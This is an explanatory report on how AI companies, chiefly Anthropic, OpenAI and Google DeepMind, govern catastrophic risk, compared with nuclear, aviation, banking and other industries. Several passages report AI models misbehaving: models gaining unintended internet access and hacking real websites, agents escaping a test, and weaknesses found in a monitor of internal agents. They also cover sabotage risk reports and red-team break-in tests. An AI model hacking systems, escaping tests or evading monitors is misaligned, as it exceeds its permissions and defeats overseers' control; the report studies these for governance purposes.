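Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough. Under rules Anthropic adopted in October 2024, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares the final decision on a release with a safety officer, whereas OpenAI's chief executive makes that decision alone. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, relies on committees of senior staff and publishes much less about what they decide.

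### Who does what at Anthropic

Anthropic first published its rules for catastrophic risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's framework. The second series of the policy committed the company to keeping a responsible scaling officer, who checks that staff follow the policy, receives reports of breaches, and approves training and release decisions together with the chief executive. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief scientist, took over the post in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. A founder is hard for colleagues to ignore, but also has a large financial interest in the company's growth.

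Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests models for dangerous abilities. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes how Newton Cheng, who ran the team's cybersecurity tests in late 2024, launched a thousand copies of a model and told them to break into simulated computers and steal data. The team ran thousands of such tests that October. Its head, Logan Graham, was responsible for determining when a model was too dangerous to release. The officer and chief executive decide how to respond to the team's evidence.

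Other employees challenge the company's written arguments. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models taking harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. Two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote a separate review, which Anthropic published alongside the report and an assessment by METR, an outside organization. Readers could therefore compare the report's argument with both reviews, which is rare among the companies discussed so far.

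Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, also contains a review by Claude, the company's own model. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Claude's review warned that a company may end up improving its models' scores on the tests it knows it will use. The objection is sensible, but the review has little value as an independent check because the report is about Claude itself and closely related models.

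The board of directors approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of the board. In April 2026 the company gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report, but METR reviewed two parts of it.

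The founders can resist the Trust if they stay united. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing, explains that they hold a special class of share and can overrule the Trust with the employees' support. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust is a good governance body but isn't focused on AI safety.

So the chief executive and the officer can stop a release, and the board can change the rules they decide by. The red team and the internal reviewers can only advise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, describes its governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones.

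### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels, and until May 2025 it released every model under the second level, ASL-2. Its policy called for ASL-3 if a model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological or chemical weapon.

Tests of Claude Opus 4 could not rule this out. In one trial, non-specialists wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon, and those using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Kaplan on someone trying to make a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu: "our modeling suggests that this might be possible."

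Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 protections. The company added software that reads requests and answers and blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also paid outsiders to find ways around this software and tightened security against theft of the model. Anthropic described the step as a precaution because it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold that requires these protections.

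This is good evidence that the testers affected a product. Anthropic had released its previous models without these protections, its written policy linked the protections to a test result, and the officer responsible for the policy publicly gave that result as the reason. However, Anthropic had been building the safeguards since at least October 2024, so the finding may not have delayed the launch, and a company can accept such a finding much more easily than one that would hold up a product for six months.

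Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May, eight days before the launch. Until then, the only insiders the standard didn't cover were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the company no longer had to protect the model from theft by one of its own skilled engineers.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August 2026 report disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with Anthropic's models over eleven months without these filters. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and better known to the company, and Anthropic reported the lapse itself. But a bank or an airline would expect its second line to notice within days that a required control was missing from a whole channel.

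### How widely to release Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it decided not to make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. It gave access to a group of large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before criminals had one as capable.

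The reason was the red team's results. Its staff asked models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. It also found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to restrict the model's release, as the company wrote in the accompanying safety report. The policy's thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, models that might sabotage important work, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic restricted the release because of what the red team found.

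The testers seem to have had more influence here than with Opus 4, since Anthropic gave up sales of its best model. The company may also have had other motives, because a powerful model is expensive to run and the limited release attracted much attention from large customers. No public minutes or emails show whether executives had first planned a general release.

Anthropic also held back an early version of this model from most employees for a 24-hour review, the first time it had done so. A day is very little time to find out how a model behaves, but the August report includes a section on review before internal use, so the step has become part of the company's process. Such reviews matter more now that some models are never released, because blocking a release does nothing to limit the risks of a model used only inside the company. The August report describes one that Anthropic intends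 to keep internal, called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than the public Mythos 5.

### Revising the promises

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define each safety level before it reached the one below, so it should have defined ASL-4, including the warning signs that a model was approaching it, before training an ASL-3 model. When Obsolete pointed out in May 2025 that it hadn't, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and cited an October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4, though it lacked the detailed warning signs.

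The October 2024 revision had also dealt with some lapses. Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It extended the deadline to six months, saying that the extra three days had produced better tests and that a short interval encouraged rushed ones. This is reasonable, but some scepticism is understandable because Anthropic doubled a deadline it had missed.

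Anthropic replaced the whole structure on 24 February 2026. Under the earlier policy, it would delay development if it could not reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level. The new policy separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to put in place whatever others do from more demanding ones that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that, in practice, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

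Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Every developer can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, none will pause. Anthropic tried to limit this problem by promising to follow the stricter recommendations where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

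The old thresholds had also become difficult to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". The new policy requires the company to publish risk reports that argue its case in full. It also requires roadmaps of safety goals, which the company describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

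Mowshowitz argues that a company should have to meet a much higher standard before it changes a rule that is about to constrain it. He expects Anthropic to adjust any threshold that a model crosses in a seemingly harmless way, but he also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good decisions so far about what to release.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the officer, the red team or the internal reviewers supported these revisions. The visible corrections came from outside those groups. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded its definition of accelerated progress after readers found it ambiguous, and confirmed that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

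METR then examined the new kind of report and found, in a review published in May, that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR had read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and had asked the company more than two dozen questions. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The review changed Anthropic's reporting, but there is no sign that it affected the systems the company built.

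### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

The most consequential threshold in the 2026 policy concerns AI that speeds up the development of better AI, because such AI could bring every other danger sooner than the company had planned for. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that the company observes or expects progress at double its earlier rate and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

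Doubling the rate is more demanding than it may sound. Suppose a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods each year, a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate would mean fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

Anthropic gave METR internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and let it interview staff. METR published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed most of the change to AI. Employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but this is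 weaker evidence than the index because people are poor judges of their own productivity.

METR also reviewed the public and private versions of the August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This criticism is serious because the 2026 policy offers the public risk reports in place of firmer promises. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates, so outsiders cannot judge how large the understatement was.

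McCandlish replied for the company the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would help others go faster too.

Anthropic changed its official position on the AI self-improvement threshold within days. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company told investors in a filing that it might soon reach the threshold, that no current model had done so, and that it had not always recognised a large acceleration promptly in the past. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* dates that version of the filing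 to 2 November. In the 10 November version, the company treated the threshold as met because of what it expected from future models.

METR's reports came out between the two filings, and one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, had said publicly that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The outside reviewers therefore probably at least hastened the announcement. But Anthropic was already examining the question, and a company about to sell shares has a strong legal reason to tell investors about known risks. The numbers were also open to dispute, since a true figure of 1.5 would fall well short of doubling. It is unknown whether Anthropic's own reviewers had pressed for the same conclusion before November.

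Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, and regularly test Claude's behaviour. The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. Under them, a developer would need to make a strong case that even its own chief executive could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe.

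Anthropic then slowed some of its work. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and held back one model from full internal use. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the postponement and that the delay had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. He promised a longer delay if he was not satisfied by January.

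These steps count as changed decisions because the company had set a date for the training and gave safety as its reason for moving it. Amodei announced them, but it isn't clear who first proposed them. He also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic may use a new frontier model to improve later ones, although the same post recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, roughly one every month or two, so a 14-day wait would take up between a quarter and a half of the time between models.

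### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Some of the pressure on Anthropic came from its own staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The newsletter also reported that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had reviewed the pilot report, personally put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk.

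Hubinger's estimate shows that one of Anthropic's main internal reviewers shares much of Coxon's fear, yet Hubinger has chosen to stay. This makes Coxon's warning harder to dismiss as the view of an outlier. But Coxon was criticising the general direction of both companies, so we can learn little from it about who wins particular arguments inside Anthropic.

Anthropic's position was that the whole industry should slow down together. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei urged developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow down alone and expected to lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to build better AI. The six-week postponement in November went a little beyond that position.

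Anthropic's monitoring had given staff reason to worry. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found this only when the break-in at Hugging Face led it to review old records. In August it raised its estimate of the risk posed by misbehaving models from "very low" to "low".

### Google DeepMind's two councils

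Google DeepMind described its internal reviewers in an April 2025 post. The Responsibility and Safety Council assesses research, projects and partnerships against Google's published AI principles. Its co-chairs at the time were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice-president. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from future systems that could match or surpass people at most intellectual work.

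Both councils include senior leaders, so warnings reach them directly. But as with Waymo's Safety Board, some of the people who judge the risk also share responsibility for the company's success. The councils also do not control the standard they apply. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, which left a council reviewing a military project under those principles with fewer grounds to object.

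Google DeepMind's counterpart to the policies at Anthropic and OpenAI is the Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024. It defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Staff set an alert threshold below each level, so that a model should trigger a warning before it becomes dangerous. If a model triggers a warning, they draw up a response plan, which the two councils or a compliance council at Google may have to approve.

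A third version, published in September 2025, added a level for models that could manipulate the beliefs of large numbers of people, and gave more detail on models that might resist human control. Google DeepMind already reviewed a safety case before releasing a model that had reached a critical level. The new version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Like its two rivals, Google DeepMind makes some of its protections depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

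No public record shows either council stopping or delaying a release. The most detailed account is of a review by a predecessor, the Institutional Review Committee, which considered how to release AlphaFold, software that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts in biosecurity, bioethics and other fields, then made the predictions widely available. The consultation may have affected how it presented them, but DeepMind published no earlier plan for comparison.

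The effects of the framework itself are better documented. In August 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that reasons for longer, had reached the alert threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, and that it had added safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic made a similar decision about Opus 4, but no named officer at Google DeepMind has explained who made the decision there.

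### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without the safety report that normally accompanies a major model. It had promised governments, most recently at a summit in Seoul in 2024, to be open about how it tests and manages severe risks. A short report appeared on 16 April. It did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, and experts told TechCrunch that it had too little detail to show whether Google had kept its promises. Google published a fuller version at the end of April.

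Google defended the March release as experimental and said it had tested the model beforehand. It later maintained that it was fulfilling its public commitments, but in August 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing it of breaking them. Millions of people could use the model, so calling it experimental did little to reduce the harm it could have done had it been dangerous.

The fuller documentation showed that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, though not the critical level, and that Google DeepMind had responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. Users might have wanted to know this in March. Google DeepMind's reviewers may well have known it before the release and reasonably decided that the model was safe to release. But they published no decision, and an outsider reading the April report could not have told whether they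 had reviewed the model carefully or skipped the review.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools on 15 October 2026, broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors use. Staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

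METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's permission. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes METR's access as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

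Altman had promised similar "employee-like access" at OpenAI in September. The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower:

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | A specific task for each, such as METR's study of one large training run |
| Talking to staff | Any employee, with a few excluded subjects | Apollo can speak freely only to pre-approved employees |
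| Internal systems | Tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, data and records, with no access to Slack |
| Publication | No veto, with redactions in narrow categories | Differs by assessor; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for often approving the individual assessors as well. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' announcements support much of the article's account. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

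Narrow assessments can still find problems. In October METR reported in its *Updates* that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. But none of the four agreements at OpenAI covers checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers an evaluator's main job.

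Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is somewhat generous, because a bank examiner works for an agency with legal powers over the bank, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. It cannot order anyone to stop a training run, so its influence depends on what it publishes and whether investors, governments or Anthropic's executives act on it.

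Apollo's assessors also can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells them about a problem unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, recalled hearing outside auditors bargain with the company over small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised. Balesni had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all.

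## How the cases compare and what carries over to AI companies

The nine cases differ in the staff's formal power, in who hears their warnings and in who outside the organisation can back them up. Boeing employees with delegated authority could refuse to approve a design, yet those who knew that a test pilot had found an MCAS failure to be catastrophic did not tell the FAA. Anthropic's testers could only advise, but the company restricted its best model because of their results.

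| Case | Formal power | Reporting line | Outside backing | Best documented changed decision | Clearest failure | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Plant safety engineers advise; INPO grades plants | Technical executive off site; INPO tells chief executives | Regulator, insurer, other utilities | Stopped: Peach Bottom shutdown, 1987 | Warning unanswered before Three Mile Island | INPO still inspects plants; most start-ups have not joined |
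| NASA | Can refuse agreement and escalate | Senior officials outside the programme | Investigators, after accidents | Delayed: STS-119 launch, 2009 | Managers refused to seek images of Columbia's wing, 2003 | Starliner flight now classed as a mishap |
| Airlines and Boeing | Boeing's delegated staff can refuse approvals | Accountable executive at airlines; chief engineer at Boeing | FAA | Altered: an airline's cabin checks after a tail strike | Boeing dismissed or neglected warnings about MCAS | Boeing must declare its safety system compliant by May 2027 |
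| Banks | Monitor limits; sometimes force sales | Chief executive and board committee | Federal Reserve | None at a single bank; the evidence is statistical | JPMorgan traders enlarged positions despite breaches, 2012 | Rules require risk officers at large banks |
| Microsoft | Could withhold approval; executives could override | Central group, then cloud division, now central security office | None until a government review in 2024 | Stopped: new Windows code, 2002 | Theft of an old signing key, 2023 | Group dissolved; security deputies sit in product groups |
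| Self-driving cars | None at Uber before its crash; Waymo's board can hold back software | Senior executives | Permit and car safety regulators | Altered: Uber's slower tests with two operators, 2018 | Cruise kept its fleet running, 2023 | Of the three services, only Waymo's remains |
| Facebook | Test and propose; Public Policy could block | Head of integrity | None | Altered: emergency election settings, 2020 | Veto of changes to group recommendations, 2020 | Team dispersed |
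| OpenAI | Recommend; chief executive decides | Research executive; board committee oversees | Invited assessors; California's lawsuit | Stopped: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Unmonitored tests led to the Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Staff spread among teams; OpenAI denies a break-up |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Anthropic's officer shares approval with the chief executive; Google DeepMind's councils review | Founders and senior leaders | METR, at Anthropic's invitation | Altered: limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic's contractors worked without bioweapon filters for eleven months | Anthropic has postponed its next training run |

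Four of the eight decisions stopped or delayed work, and four changed it. The risk function was not solely responsible for all of them. Bill Gates ordered the Windows halt, and nobody shut Peach Bottom until contract engineers went to the regulator. STS-119 and GPT-6.1 Astra are the best evidence that the risk function made a difference, because the shuttle programme had said in writing that it wanted to fly and OpenAI had planned a release.

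In five of the failures (NASA, Boeing, JPMorgan, Cruise and Facebook), someone raised a concern and managers overruled or neglected it. At Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as far as is publicly known, nobody was checking the part that failed. More power to object would have done little for those three companies, which needed to check more areas. Boeing's 2023 door-plug inspection was clearly only paperwork.

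### Four explanations

People can change what their organisation does without the authority to stop work, as the contract engineers at Peach Bottom, Facebook's Civic Integrity team and Anthropic's testers all did. But at Cruise, the safety and engineering teams lacked that authority, and two executives said no when they asked about grounding the fleet. At OpenAI in September 2026, the people on duty had the power to end a run but were slow to use it. Stop authority seems to matter most when there is no time to persuade anyone, and only if its holders know they should use it. Sometimes a smaller power would be enough, as at Babcock and Wilcox, where the engineers mainly needed a right to an answer by a fixed date.

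A safety team's independence from the product's budget explains whether the team speaks up better than it explains what the company decides. NASA's safety staff said little during Columbia's flight partly because the shuttle programme paid for most of their work. But OpenAI and Microsoft show that this independence isn't necessary for a company to act on safety. OpenAI's head of safety answers to an executive who is also responsible for research, and Gates was Microsoft's chief software architect when he stopped Windows development. Independence also doesn't ensure that executives act on warnings. Philadelphia Electric's executives had no control over INPO's budget, but INPO had been warning them for more than two years when the regulator shut their plant.

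The regulator could force the company to act, which is the best argument for outside backing. American reactor owners also have a financial reason to want one another inspected. As Reddy explains, each must help pay for a major accident at anyone else's plant, on top of buying its own insurance.

Several failures happened under a regulator's supervision. The NRC's inspector saw rust at Davis-Besse, the Federal Reserve supervised Silicon Valley Bank, and the FAA had already taken over issuing certificates for the 737 MAX when the aircraft with the missing bolts left the factory. Microsoft in 2002, Facebook in 2020 and Anthropic in April 2026 changed their plans without a regulator's order. The NRC succeeded at Peach Bottom because it had both the power to act and an accurate account from people inside the control room.

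A recent disaster could explain three of the decisions, since Microsoft, Uber and OpenAI each acted within a year of one. It does not explain NASA's decision to delay STS-119, which came six years after the loss of Columbia, or Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview, since Anthropic had not had a disaster. The effect of a disaster also wears off. NASA lost Columbia 17 years after Challenger, and the banks that suffered most in 1998 did not strengthen their risk functions more than other banks did.

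On balance, disasters best explain when companies act, and outside power, such as a regulator's, best explains why resistant companies eventually give in. The two are hard to separate because regulators usually step in after a disaster. This ranking of explanations is tentative, since it rests on eight decisions chosen largely because they are well documented.

### Central teams and staff in product groups

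Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI each moved risk staff out of a central team. The best argument for this is that people who work beside the engineers know more and learn it sooner. A biologist sitting with the people who train a model may hear in March about an ability that a central reviewer would first read about in a June report. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reported that OpenAI's research chief made a similar argument in July 2026, when the company still had the post of head of preparedness. A central team can also become a place where colleagues file warnings and nobody acts on them, as an article in The Next Web points out.

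The best argument for a central team is that somebody has to press for unpopular measures, which is harder for a specialist whose manager has a launch date to meet. A central team also has a leader whom staff and regulators can hold responsible, and it can notice a danger that two specialists each think is the other's job.

These reorganisations don't show whether a central team works better than dispersed staff. Microsoft neglected its identity system both before and after it dissolved its security group. Facebook had far fewer people working on elections in 2022, two years after it broke up its team, but that was a midterm year and executives had other priorities by then. OpenAI's largest interventions came after it dispersed its staff, but also after the Hugging Face break-in. None of the three companies tested the question by keeping a central team for some products and dispersing staff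 for others.

Microsoft and OpenAI also changed where risk staff worked and whom they reported to at the same time, but a company can choose these separately. The utilities' own safety engineers worked inside the plant but reported to a company executive elsewhere, and Microsoft's newer security deputies work in product groups but report to a central office. This arrangement looks like the best compromise because it keeps the specialists' knowledge without putting a product manager in charge of their pay. It still needs someone at the centre with time to combine their findings.

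### Internal audit and risk officers

Companies have used internal auditors since the 1930s, and Gomez and colleagues set out what such auditors could examine at an AI company:

- the model itself, including whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect how it really behaves
- the systems around it, such as access controls, monitoring and the response to incidents
- governance, meaning who makes each decision and how staff can take a disagreement higher

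Audits of models can delay releases and go out of date fastest. Ordinary IT auditors could do much of the work on the surrounding systems, where some of the worst recent failures occurred. Comparing a list of every OpenAI experiment that used software tools with a list of those being monitored could have revealed the gap in monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in, and the auditor would not have needed to know how to train a model. A similar check could have found the unfiltered contractor channel at Anthropic.

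Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The head could see the most sensitive material, while each specialist saw only what their task required. Schuett adds that auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers, giving a worried researcher someone to tell besides a manager or an outside evaluator. But audits slow people down, their quality depends on who does them, and senior managers may gain control of the auditors.

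A chief risk officer would challenge decisions before they were final. Stelling and colleagues consider having such an officer good practice, and found the closest match at Anthropic. However, they couldn't tell whether its responsible scaling officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them. The distinction matters because an officer who has approved a release is badly placed to criticise it. Evidence from banks also suggests that giving someone the title is not enough.

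The scores that Stelling and colleagues first published in December 2025 show how little of this the companies had promised. These are some of the results for governance:

| What the policy promises | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Highest of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| External audit | 50% | 75% | 10% | 90% |
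| Board risk committee | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | 90% |
| Risk governance overall | 35% | 49% | 12% | 49% |

Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance lags because companies have not adopted existing methods, while some ways of measuring AI risk may still need to be invented. If they are right, governance is the easiest area for companies to improve.

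Some scores are out of date. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, but in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR the right to publish without a veto. The scores also measure promises rather than conduct. OpenAI, for example, scored zero on both having a risk officer and internal audit, but it stopped major training twice in 2026.

Broader gradings have a similar limit. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for the breadth of its tests, but OpenAI's agents escaped from one of its tests that same month.

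### How many people work on safety

A Bloomberg column in Mint reported a 2026 estimate that 373 people worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. The companies declined to provide numbers, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for the estimate. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. It counted generously, including temporary fellows and people who report bugs for rewards, but it probably missed staff who give little detail about their work in their profiles.

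OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, but again gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the real number. This is a fair objection to any count at a company that spreads its specialists across teams. Still, even if the true total were three times as high, about nine in ten employees would not be working on safety.

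Headcount is a poor guide to influence. Facebook's Civic Integrity team had about 300 people when the company dispersed it. Glass.ai's count of safety staff includes people who work on everyday harms, such as damage to users' mental health, so presumably fewer work on catastrophic risks.

### An INPO for AI companies

David Victor, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, who sits on INPO's advisory board, proposes a similar body for AI in *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Experts would review each company's work and spread what they learned, while government would still punish offenders. INPO borrows many of its inspectors from other utilities. Victor expects AI companies to be less willing to lend their best engineers or show trade secrets to a rival's staff, so his body would hire engineers who worry about AI and pay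 them well. He would start with the few big companies working in the United States.

The AI companies have a motive to join. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, describes them as hostages of one another, much as Rees described the utilities after Three Mile Island. But Victor thinks industries regulate themselves largely because they fear harsher government rules, and he doubts that Washington can still make that threat believable. According to Rees, INPO's success depended on such a threat.

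INPO's recent trouble recruiting start-ups is another reason for doubt. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that several nuclear start-ups were reluctant to join. Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups* reports that only one of nine has joined, although every earlier operator had. It quotes a former NRC official who says such companies question any cost that does not directly add to profit. As young companies racing to build something new, these start-ups resemble AI developers more than the utilities of 1979 did, so their reluctance is a bad sign for a voluntary AI scheme.

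Other proposals would make the rules binding. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) describes a plan that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, published in July 2026. The plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers pay for and a federal agency supervises. An article in Lawfare argues for the same kind of body, whose rules the government could approve or change. Members could not simply ignore these rules the way Philadelphia Electric ignored INPO's advice. But companies may tell an inspector less if an admission can lead to a penalty.

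Insurers could supply some of the pressure instead. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that American car insurers fund independent safety ratings and want them to be accurate because insurers pay for crashes. An AI developer that chooses its own evaluator lacks that incentive. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood gains from protections that no single household would pay for. But insurers set prices using past claims, and there have been no catastrophic claims involving AI.

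### Objections to the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about weapons and treaties rather than reactor safety. Critics of the analogy object that AI has far more uses than a nuclear weapon, is harder to detect and changes faster. Hatz replies that these differences can also be instructive, because it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The objections are therefore most useful when applied to particular practices.

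One objection is that airlines and reactor owners learned from accidents, while AI companies have had few, and AI researchers have nothing like the archive of crashes that the Commercial Aviation Safety Team studied. Stelling and colleagues also note that some AI disasters could be irreversible. Near misses can partly make up for the lack of accidents. Operators could have learned most of what they needed to know at Three Mile Island from the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, and the AI companies now have many incidents of their own to study. However, a model that could help someone make a pathogen might contribute to a disaster without causing a smaller accident first. Nine of the twelve companies also scored zero on commitments to look for unknown kinds of risk.

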